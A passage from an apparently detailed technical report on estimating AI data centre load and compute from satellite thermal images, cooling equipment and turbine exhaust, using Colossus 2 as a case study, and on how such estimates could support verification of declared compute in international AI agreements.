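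**Viewing angle.** Landsat looks almost straight down, within 7.5° of vertical, so the angle hardly affects its 100 m pixels. Commercial satellites revisit sites frequently by looking sideways. According to UP42's *HotSat-1, 2023 archive*, HotSat-1 could return to a site at 40° latitude every day only if the customer accepted views up to 45° from vertical. With a limit of 30°, it could return every two days. At 45° its pixels grew from 3.5 to 6.8 m, so each covered nearly four times the area.

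A slanted view also shows different surfaces from an overhead one. At 45°, a cooling unit 5 m tall hides a 5 m strip of whatever is behind it, and the camera sees the unit's side as well as its fans. One side may be warmer than the other because it was in the sun all day while the other was in shade. The analyst can compare only images taken from similar angles and the same direction, but must then wait longer for each one. Two images taken from opposite sides on the same night would show how large the effect is at a particular site.

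**Cooling controls.** None of these precautions helps if the fans keep the equipment at the same temperature whatever the load. δ is then close to zero, and the formula gives an almost unlimited number of required images. An analyst can check whether a site behaves this way by observing it during a metered change in load, or by examining its cooling control settings, which only the operator can supply.

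## Evidence from cooling equipment and turbine exhaust

An analyst can count a site's cooling equipment even if fans hold it at the same temperature at every load. The count indicates the largest load the site could cool, though not the load it draws. Some data centres also burn gas to generate their own electricity, and satellites can measure pollution from the exhaust, which shows that the generators are running.

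### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a site's power capacity from a satellite photograph. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up. Counting the fans requires pixels of about 30 cm or less. A regression then gives the heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses a different model for cooling towers. Two formulas convert the result into power:

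IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead covers heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity.

The main uncertainty is that the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat, depending on its fan speed and on how much warmer its liquid is than the air. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate. The current description of the method attributes this range to the "operating point", while an earlier version, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, attributed it to fan speed, which a photograph cannot show.

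The errors found in practice are smaller. For Google's Omaha building, the model estimated about 210 MW of cooling, close to the roughly 212 MW calculated from the cooling-tower water flow listed in a permit. However, the permit figure is a nominal rating and does not show how much heat the towers remove on a particular day. At sites with another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave 77 to 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so those results partly show how well it fits known cases.

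Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 946 MW therefore has an 80% range of about 676 to 1,324 MW. Epoch AI also says that average power use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. Applying both ranges gives an average IT power of about 405 to 1,060 MW for the site.

Permits can narrow the capacity estimate. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. The total often matches the site's peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. SynMax's figure of 120 MW per building, taken from reported capacities,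 is lower than all six, possibly because it measures something different.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so they need a different method. Guidi and colleagues used machine learning to estimate missing capacities from floor area, climate and other features. This doesn't require seeing the cooling equipment, but it could underestimate the capacity of new AI sites that have much more power per unit of floor area than the buildings the model was trained on.

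### What photographs can and cannot show

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) tests ordinary satellite photographs on two sites. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. A photograph from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", a possibility acknowledged in the study. It had also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but builders were still working on the roof in November. Photographs are good evidence against such claims because they show the construction directly.

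The other site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 the company then had permission to use. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as evidence of compliance. A thermal image can show how many of the turbines present are running. The Southern Environmental Law Center's thermal images from April 2025 showed more than 30 running, according to Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*.

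Photographs also gave a reasonable idea of the site's grid supply. The local utility had put the planned capacity of one substation at 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so the study inferred a capacity of roughly 150 MW for it too, which agreed with the utility's plans. The cooling estimates for the whole site were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) now gives 340 MW of IT power.

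The Federation of American Scientists considers photographs better for tracking a data centre's construction than for monitoring the finished site, where often only the vehicles change. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, where photographs can't show them, and a nearby substation may serve other customers. The Federation suggests thermal imaging as a next step.

### Power figures for Colossus 2

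SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, Colossus 2, gets power from a gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. Published figures for its power differ widely because the site has grown quickly and the sources count different things.

The early counts of cooling equipment agree well. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports 121 on 8 September. Both put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW.

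In January 2026 Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true figure was twice that, the cooling could have supported only 700 MW, so a rough count was enough to cast serious doubt on the claim. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had also overestimated the site's growth, forecasting that it would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February.

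A lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that the gas plant had at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported 59 turbines, based on regulators' correspondence, about twice as many as xAI had publicly acknowledged. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 69 by August.

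| Date | Power | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | About 200 MW | Cooling capacity | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | IT power | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | 1 GW | Power claimed by Musk | 3DTested |
| January 2026 | 350 MW | Cooling capacity | 3DTested |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | IT power | Epoch AI |
| 7 April 2026 | At least 495 MW | Alleged generating capacity | The Vanguard USA |
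| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | IT power | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 GW | "Computing power demand" | Gauld and colleagues |
| 15 August 2026 | 1,771 MW | Rated capacity of installed turbines | Gauld and colleagues |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | IT power | Epoch AI |
| February 2027 | 1,531 MW | Projected IT power | Epoch AI |

The July figure may include Colossus 1, because the measuredai article that Gauld and colleagues cite in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* has a subtitle giving a gigawatt for the cluster's data centres combined. The 1,246 MW that Epoch AI describes the site as "drawing" is a capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) makes clear that the IT power figures do not measure actual draw.

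The June figure of 946 MW also depends heavily on the company's own statements. Its stock-market filing lists clusters of about 210 and 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW, or about 830 MW in total. Epoch AI takes these figures to mean server power and multiplies them by 1.14 to include other IT equipment, which gives 946 MW. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates are consistent with the filing, given the error in the method, but a verifier checking the company's declaration should use them rather than the 946 MW figure.

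### Nitrogen oxides from the gas plant

Gas turbines burn fuel at temperatures high enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can measure it. NASA's TEMPO instrument does this every hour of daylight across the contiguous United States. Its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 km, much larger than a gas plant, but the plant's plume can extend for many kilometres.

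Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO to estimate the plant's average emissions for each two-week period from August 2025 to August 2026:

1. They collected the cloud-free images and discarded those with winds below 3 metres per second.
2. They rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them. This lined up the plumes and reduced the background noise.
3. They subtracted an average from before the turbines arrived, scaled to match current upwind pollution, to remove the NO₂ from the rest of Memphis.
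4. They added up the NO₂ along lines across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed, which gives the amount of gas passing each line per hour. They kept only the highest fifth of these estimates, because chemical reactions make the estimates too low both close to the plant and far from it.
5. They multiplied by 1.38 to convert NO₂ to total NOx, and by a further 1.78 to correct the method's tendency to underestimate.

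The last correction comes from seven American power plants that continuously measure their own emissions. Before correction, the satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants. The correlation with the plants' measurements was 0.77. The seven plants were in remote places, so the error may be larger in a city. Thermal estimates of load have not yet been tested this way.

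The first detectable plume appeared in December 2025, when emissions were about 530 ± 220 kg of NOx an hour. After February 2026 they averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour, with a peak of about 1,250 in August. Part of the ±165 comes from variation between two-week periods, some of which may reflect real changes in emissions.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's nearby Southaven power station does not explain the increase, because its own monitors recorded emissions of only about 20 kg an hour. The weather does not explain it either, because average NO₂ within 10 km of the plant was 50% higher in April–July 2026 than a year earlier, while the wind was only about 15% weaker.

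In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant, with limits that add up to about 47 kg of NOx an hour. Regulators upheld the permit in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Measured emissions were 19 ± 4 times the permitted total, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26. The permit requires every turbine to have a catalyst that removes NOx, but the permanent turbines were behind schedule, and in late July only 14 of the 69 turbines on site had a catalyst. The ratio therefore shows how much dirtier the temporary plant was than its planned replacement, and does not mean that the plant produced 19 times the permitted power.

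### Converting emissions into megawatts

Estimating generation requires an emission factor, the amount of NOx produced for each unit of electricity:

generation (MW) = emissions (kg/h) / emission factor (kg/MWh)

Gauld and colleagues calculate an emission factor of 0.93 kg/MWh for the turbines without catalysts by dividing emissions of 870 kg an hour by those turbines' average installed capacity, 933.5 MW. Using this factor to estimate generation from the same emissions would therefore just give the installed capacity again. If the turbines ran at 60% of capacity on average, they generated 560 MW and the true factor was 1.55 kg/MWh. They probably did run below full capacity, because emissions lagged behind the installation of new turbines.

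Converting emissions to power output properly would require measured emissions for each turbine model at different outputs, and a record of which turbines were running. Even then, the estimates would be too imprecise to follow small changes. In the calibration, individual two-week estimates had a random error of 213 kg an hour, or about 137 MW at 1.55 kg per MWh. With the same false-alarm rate and statistical power as in the Landsat calculations, the smallest detectable change between two such estimates would be about 540 MW. Averaging six estimates (about three months of data) on each side of the change would reduce this to roughly 220 MW.

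Cleaner turbines would make the method useless at Colossus 2, because TEMPO would not detect the plume at the permitted 47 kg an hour. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that in August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The plume could then disappear while the site's load grew, and an analyst relying on exhaust alone might conclude that the site had shut down.

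The method also fails for sites supplied by the grid. Their electricity comes from many power stations that also serve other customers, and some of those stations burn no fuel, so satellite measurements cannot be used to attribute a share of the stations' emissions to one data centre. Sites that combine grid power with generation on or near the site are also difficult to assess, because the exhaust is evidence only of the power generated locally.

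TEMPO does not cover China or Europe. Gauld and colleagues suggest using similar instruments in low orbit, which cover the whole world but typically pass over a given site only once a day.

### Combining the evidence at Colossus 2

The published thermal evidence for Colossus 2 comes from a drone. In late January 2026, Floodlight found more than a dozen of the gas plant's 27 turbines running. The lawsuit's figures work out to about 18 MW per turbine, so 13 of them could have supplied about 240 MW. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 239 MW of IT power for that month, but the whole site would need more than that, and the number of running turbines is approximate.

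| Evidence | Finding at Colossus 2 | How it limits the other estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cooling equipment | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power in June 2026 | Sets a rough upper limit on the load | Whether the equipment is running; cooling units indoors |
| Thermal signal | More than a dozen of 27 turbines running in late January 2026 | Excludes idle turbines from the generating capacity in use | The output of each turbine; activity at other times; grid power |
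| Exhaust | 870 ± 165 kg of NOx an hour after February 2026 | Shows that turbines ran for months; gives generation if the emission factor is known | Clean turbines; grid power; how the site used the electricity |

Knowing the cooling design would also make a thermal image of the data centre itself more useful, because Colossus 2 has both air-cooled chillers and large arrays of dry coolers, which an analyst should examine separately.

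Together, the measurements can expose a declaration that is far off. Suppose SpaceXAI declared that the gas plant had generated an average of 300 MW from March to mid-August 2026. The cooling equipment would be consistent with that figure, but the exhaust would imply an emission factor of 2.9 kg/MWh. A verifier could then ask for emission tests on the turbines. If the tests measured 1.5 kg/MWh, the plant must have averaged about 580 MW, nearly twice the declared figure.

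A declaration of 600 MW would be harder to challenge, because it implies a factor of 1.45, close to the test result. The ±165 kg error in the emissions would by itself allow any average from about 470 to 690 MW.

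## From estimated load to a judgement on declared compute

An analyst who has estimated a site's load still has to turn megawatts into operations before comparing the result with a declared compute level. The calculation is short:

operations = (load / PUE) / (IT power per installed chip) × (peak rate per chip) × utilisation × time

The load divided by PUE gives the IT power. Dividing the IT power by the power per installed chip, including its share of the power for the processors, memory and network equipment around it, gives the number of chips. The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that rate it achieves on real work.

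Of these quantities, a satellite can help estimate only the load and, less reliably, how long the site ran. The rest must come from the operator, a data sheet or a guess.

### One load, three generations of chips

The table applies the formula to a load of 100 MW with a PUE of 1.2, which leaves 83 MW of IT power. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.74 to include the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI derived this factor from Nvidia's GB200 system, so it is only approximate for the two older chips. The assumed utilisation is 50%, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training.

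| | GB200 (recent) | H100 (2022) | A100 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power per chip | 1,200 W | 700 W | 400 W |
| IT power per installed chip | 2,088 W | 1,218 W | 696 W |
| Number of chips | 40,000 | 68,000 | 120,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 5.0 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 0.3 × 10^15 |
| Operations in 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| Time to reach 10^25 operations | 28 hours | 41 hours | 6 days |

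The peak rates are for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most developers of frontier models now use in training. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so its rate is for 16-bit numbers.

Three sites that give off the same heat could have between 40,000 and 120,000 chips, and the one with the fewest chips would do more than five times as much computing as the one with the most. All three would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than a week, so a training run of that size could start and finish between two Landsat passes.

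Even for a known chip, the peak rate depends on the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give rates for the A100 from 19.5 × 10^12 operations a second for 32-bit numbers to 624 × 10^12 for 8-bit integers. The energy per operation also varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so they conclude that even perfect power readings would only weakly constrain estimates of the number of operations.

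The power per installed chip depends on how busy the chips are. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts for one under a stress test. By their figures, the chips and processors in an idle server draw about 12% as much power as those in a fully loaded one. If the rest of the IT equipment follows the same pattern, 83 MW could supply 68,000 H100s at full power or 122,000 with half of them idle.

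Rated power can also be misleading. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW, peaked at 8.4 kW. An analyst who divided the estimated load by the rated figure would count at least 18% too few chips.

Any agreement that mentions utilisation would have to define it, because an operator could truthfully report 90% by one definition and 50% by another. Vercellino and colleagues use the word to mean the share of servers that have a job, whatever power they draw. Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs, because chips often recalculate results during training instead of storing them.

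### Carrying the errors through

Suppose the analyst knows that the chips are H100s. Assume typical errors of 20% for the load, 8% for PUE, 15% for the power per chip and 25% for utilisation. The figure for the load is optimistic for a satellite. If the errors are independent, they combine to

√(20² + 8² + 15² + 25²) ≈ 36%

The true number of operations would then usually lie within a factor of two of the estimate, between about 0.9 and 3.6 × 10^26 for the month. A perfect measurement of the load would narrow this only to a factor of 1.8, because utilisation and power per chip would still be uncertain. If the analyst did not know which of the three chips the site used, the range would run from 0.24 to 5.3 × 10^26, a 22-fold difference.

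A better satellite would therefore do much less for an estimate of computation than a reliable statement of which chips the site contains.

### What the chips are doing

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, whatever it is calculating. Training and serving users differ in how their power use varies over time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how thousands of chips in a large training job switch together between idle and high power, while serving comes in bursts that depend on users' requests. But many of these changes take only seconds, and outdoor cooling equipment responds far more slowly. If the equipment takes about ten minutes to warm up, a load that rises and falls once a second changes its temperature by less than a thousandth as much as a slow change of the same size. A change in load that would warm the equipment by 5 K over an afternoon would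 change its temperature by only about 0.001 K if it repeated every second.

An electrical sensor on site can record these patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took about 200,000 readings a second. A detector fitted only to data from the declared work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. Ansari had pointed out the lack of false-positive rates for detecting training from power, and these results begin to supply them, though only for one chip and a small model.

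Doing the same for a whole site is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector on simulated power records and discusses other workloads whose power use resembles that of training. Both methods need a continuous electrical record, which a temperature reading every few days cannot replace.

The same chips can also run climate models or financial simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move such work to ordinary processors, or that a verifier could classify it by examining the code or how data moves between chips. Either solution needs the operator's cooperation.

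Heat also doesn't show whether the computing achieved anything. The H100 that drew 696 watts, almost its full rated power, was running a benchmark whose results nobody needed. Real work can also be inefficient. When Vercellino and colleagues adapted a language model to a new task, 16 servers finished in about a third of the time two servers took, but used roughly 2.8 times as much energy. The 16 servers needed more passes through the data to reach the same quality. An analyst who estimated progress from energy would have credited them with about 2.8 times as much progress, although both runs achieved the same result.

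### From a few images to a monthly total

Checking a limit on operations per month also requires knowing the load for the whole month, but a thermal image shows it only around the time of the satellite's pass. With a pass every eight days and half the images cloudy, Landsat provides about two clear images a month.

Two images might be enough if the load barely changed. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a training site whose computing load stays within about 8% of its average all year, but describes this as an idealisation. Suppose a site runs at 100 MW for 60% of the month and at 40 MW for the rest, for an average of 76 MW. If the satellite passes fall at random, there is a 36% chance that both images show it at 100 MW and a 16% chance that both show it at 40 MW. Even with perfect readings, the analyst would overestimate the month's energy by 32% in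 the first case and underestimate it by 47% in the second.

Sites that serve users may be particularly hard to sample, because demand changes through the day and Landsat always passes in mid-morning. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts the typical average utilisation of serving chips at 0.2 to 0.4. This figure is a model input, not a measurement, but it suggests that a site seen at a busy hour may do much less computing over a month than one would estimate from the image.

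### Testing a declared load

Since each step from load to operations adds error, an analyst would do better to test a declared load directly. This requires a declared figure with a tolerance, an estimate with an interval, and a rule for when to ask questions.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary site declares 50 MW on clear mornings, and the agreement allows 5 MW either way. The analyst has 12 clear images at 3.5 m resolution, each with a scatter of 2 K, and knows that every megawatt warms the cooling equipment by 0.1 K. The load estimated from the average of the 12 images has a standard error of 5.8 MW, so a 95% interval extends about 11 MW either side of the estimate.

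A cautious rule would be to ask questions only if the estimate's whole interval lies outside the permitted range of 45 to 55 MW. An estimate of 70 MW, with an interval of 59 to 81 MW, would lead to questions. An estimate of 62 MW would not, because its interval of 51 to 73 MW overlaps the permitted range. If the site actually ran at 50 MW, this rule would flag it about once in 200 tests. It would flag a site running at 70 MW in 74% of tests, but one running at 60 MW in only 14%.

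An overlap does not confirm the declaration. If cloud left so few images that the interval ran from 20 to 90 MW, it would overlap almost any figure the operator might declare, and the verdict should be "inconclusive". The agreement could limit how wide an interval can be and still count as support.

The parties should also agree in advance how often to run the test. An honest site at the top of its permitted range has a 2.5% chance of being flagged on the high side in each test, but a 26% chance of being flagged at least once over 12 independent tests.

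Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to an ambiguous finding. A verifier could first ask the operator for clarification, and might learn that the operator had repainted the roof. The next steps are a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A thermal flag alone would rarely justify going beyond the early steps, because most flags may be wrong.

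### How often a flag would be right

Honest declarations probably far outnumber false ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 declarations are false, and a test catches 70% of the false ones but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published error rates for a thermal test of declared load.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 35 | 15 | 50 |
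| Honest declarations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged sites, or about 27%, made false declarations. If 1% of all declarations were false instead of 5%, that share would fall to about 7%. Among sites without a flag, the share of false declarations drops from 5% to 1.7%, but the test still misses 15 false declarations.

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag more than catching more violations does. If the test caught every false declaration but wrongly flagged 10% of honest sites, a flag would be correct 34% of the time. If it caught only 70% of false declarations but wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites, a flag would be correct 79% of the time.

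If a second test with the original error rates also flagged the site, the probability would rise from 27% to 72%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Another thermal image would probably not meet that condition, because the same dirty roof could cause an error in both images. Exhaust measurements or grid records would be better, because their errors have different causes.

### What an operator could contribute

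An operator could improve these estimates without giving anyone access to its computers. The simplest way would be to share the metered load at each satellite pass, which is a few numbers a month and reveals much less than a full power record. The analyst could then check whether the temperature excess at that site follows the load at all.

An agreed calibration period would let the analyst measure how many kelvins each megawatt adds. The operator would run the site at two known loads while the satellite took images. With 12 clear images each at 50 MW and 100 MW, and a scatter of 2 K, the measured figure would have an error of 16%. The earlier test did not include this error because it treated the figure as exact. Halving the error would take 48 images at each load.

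The calibration has to cover all the site's normal operating conditions. Kimpson found that a detector whose reference recordings left out idle periods was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A thermal calibration done only in winter could fail similarly once a site switched to evaporative cooling in summer. Kimpson also found that when the reference recordings included training, the detector could later miss training without raising any alarm on declared work, which makes this mistake harder to notice. Somebody other than the operator should therefore confirm the load during a thermal calibration.

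A log of fan speeds, which cooling units were running, and hours of evaporative cooling would remove other errors by letting the analyst compare only images taken under similar conditions. If the operator also reported roof repairs and new equipment, the analyst could explain some sudden changes before they led to a dispute.

Wasil and colleagues suggest legal commitments like those in START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and the two exchanged data about their weapons. START also required each side, on request, to display some of its mobile missile launchers in the open so that the other could count them by satellite. The nearest equivalent for a data centre would be to hold its load at a stated level while a satellite passes. An AI agreement would also need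 a rule against hiding heat, because a thermal estimate is unreliable when an operator tries to mislead the analyst.

### Inspections and on-site meters

A test whose flags are usually wrong may be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already routinely uses satellite images to assess what states have told it and to plan inspections. If an agreement allows 20 inspections a year, inspecting 20 sites at random in the base-rate example would find one false declaration on average, while inspecting 20 of the flagged sites would find about five.

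Thermal sensing also needs no access to the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as an advantage of remote sensing, but describes the approach as less precise than inspection and suited to finding major discrepancies.

By contrast, a meter on the supply cables works under cloud and at night, and it measures the month's total energy directly. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre. If the meters are accurate to 1%, the error at a load of 100 MW is 1 MW, far smaller than any load change a satellite could detect.

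Inspectors can also count the chips, which removes the largest unknown in the conversion. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could then compare the available chip-hours with the number the declared work requires. If 68,000 H100s run for 30 days, they provide about 49 million chip-hours. A declared training run of 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation accounts for 28 million, so the operator has to explain the other 21 million. A satellite cannot count the chips or prove that the declared run took place.

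Existing proposals reflect these advantages. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites, but the comparison lists satellites only as a way to find hidden facilities, not to monitor known ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that physical inspections could often replace technical methods that are not ready.

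If the parties have meters they trust, a thermal estimate of load adds little to the meter readings. The case for thermal sensing is stronger at sites without trusted meters, because an agreement is new or a state refuses access. Even there, the inspection example depends on error rates that no one has demonstrated, and estimates from free Landsat images are unlikely to reach those rates for any change smaller than a shutdown.

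Thermal sensing could still help check that the meters cover the whole site. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat emissions, because a meter records only the power flowing through the cables it is attached to. If the meters showed 40 MW and a well-calibrated thermal estimate gave 80 MW with an error of 6 MW, inspectors would have good reason to look for an unmetered cable or generator.
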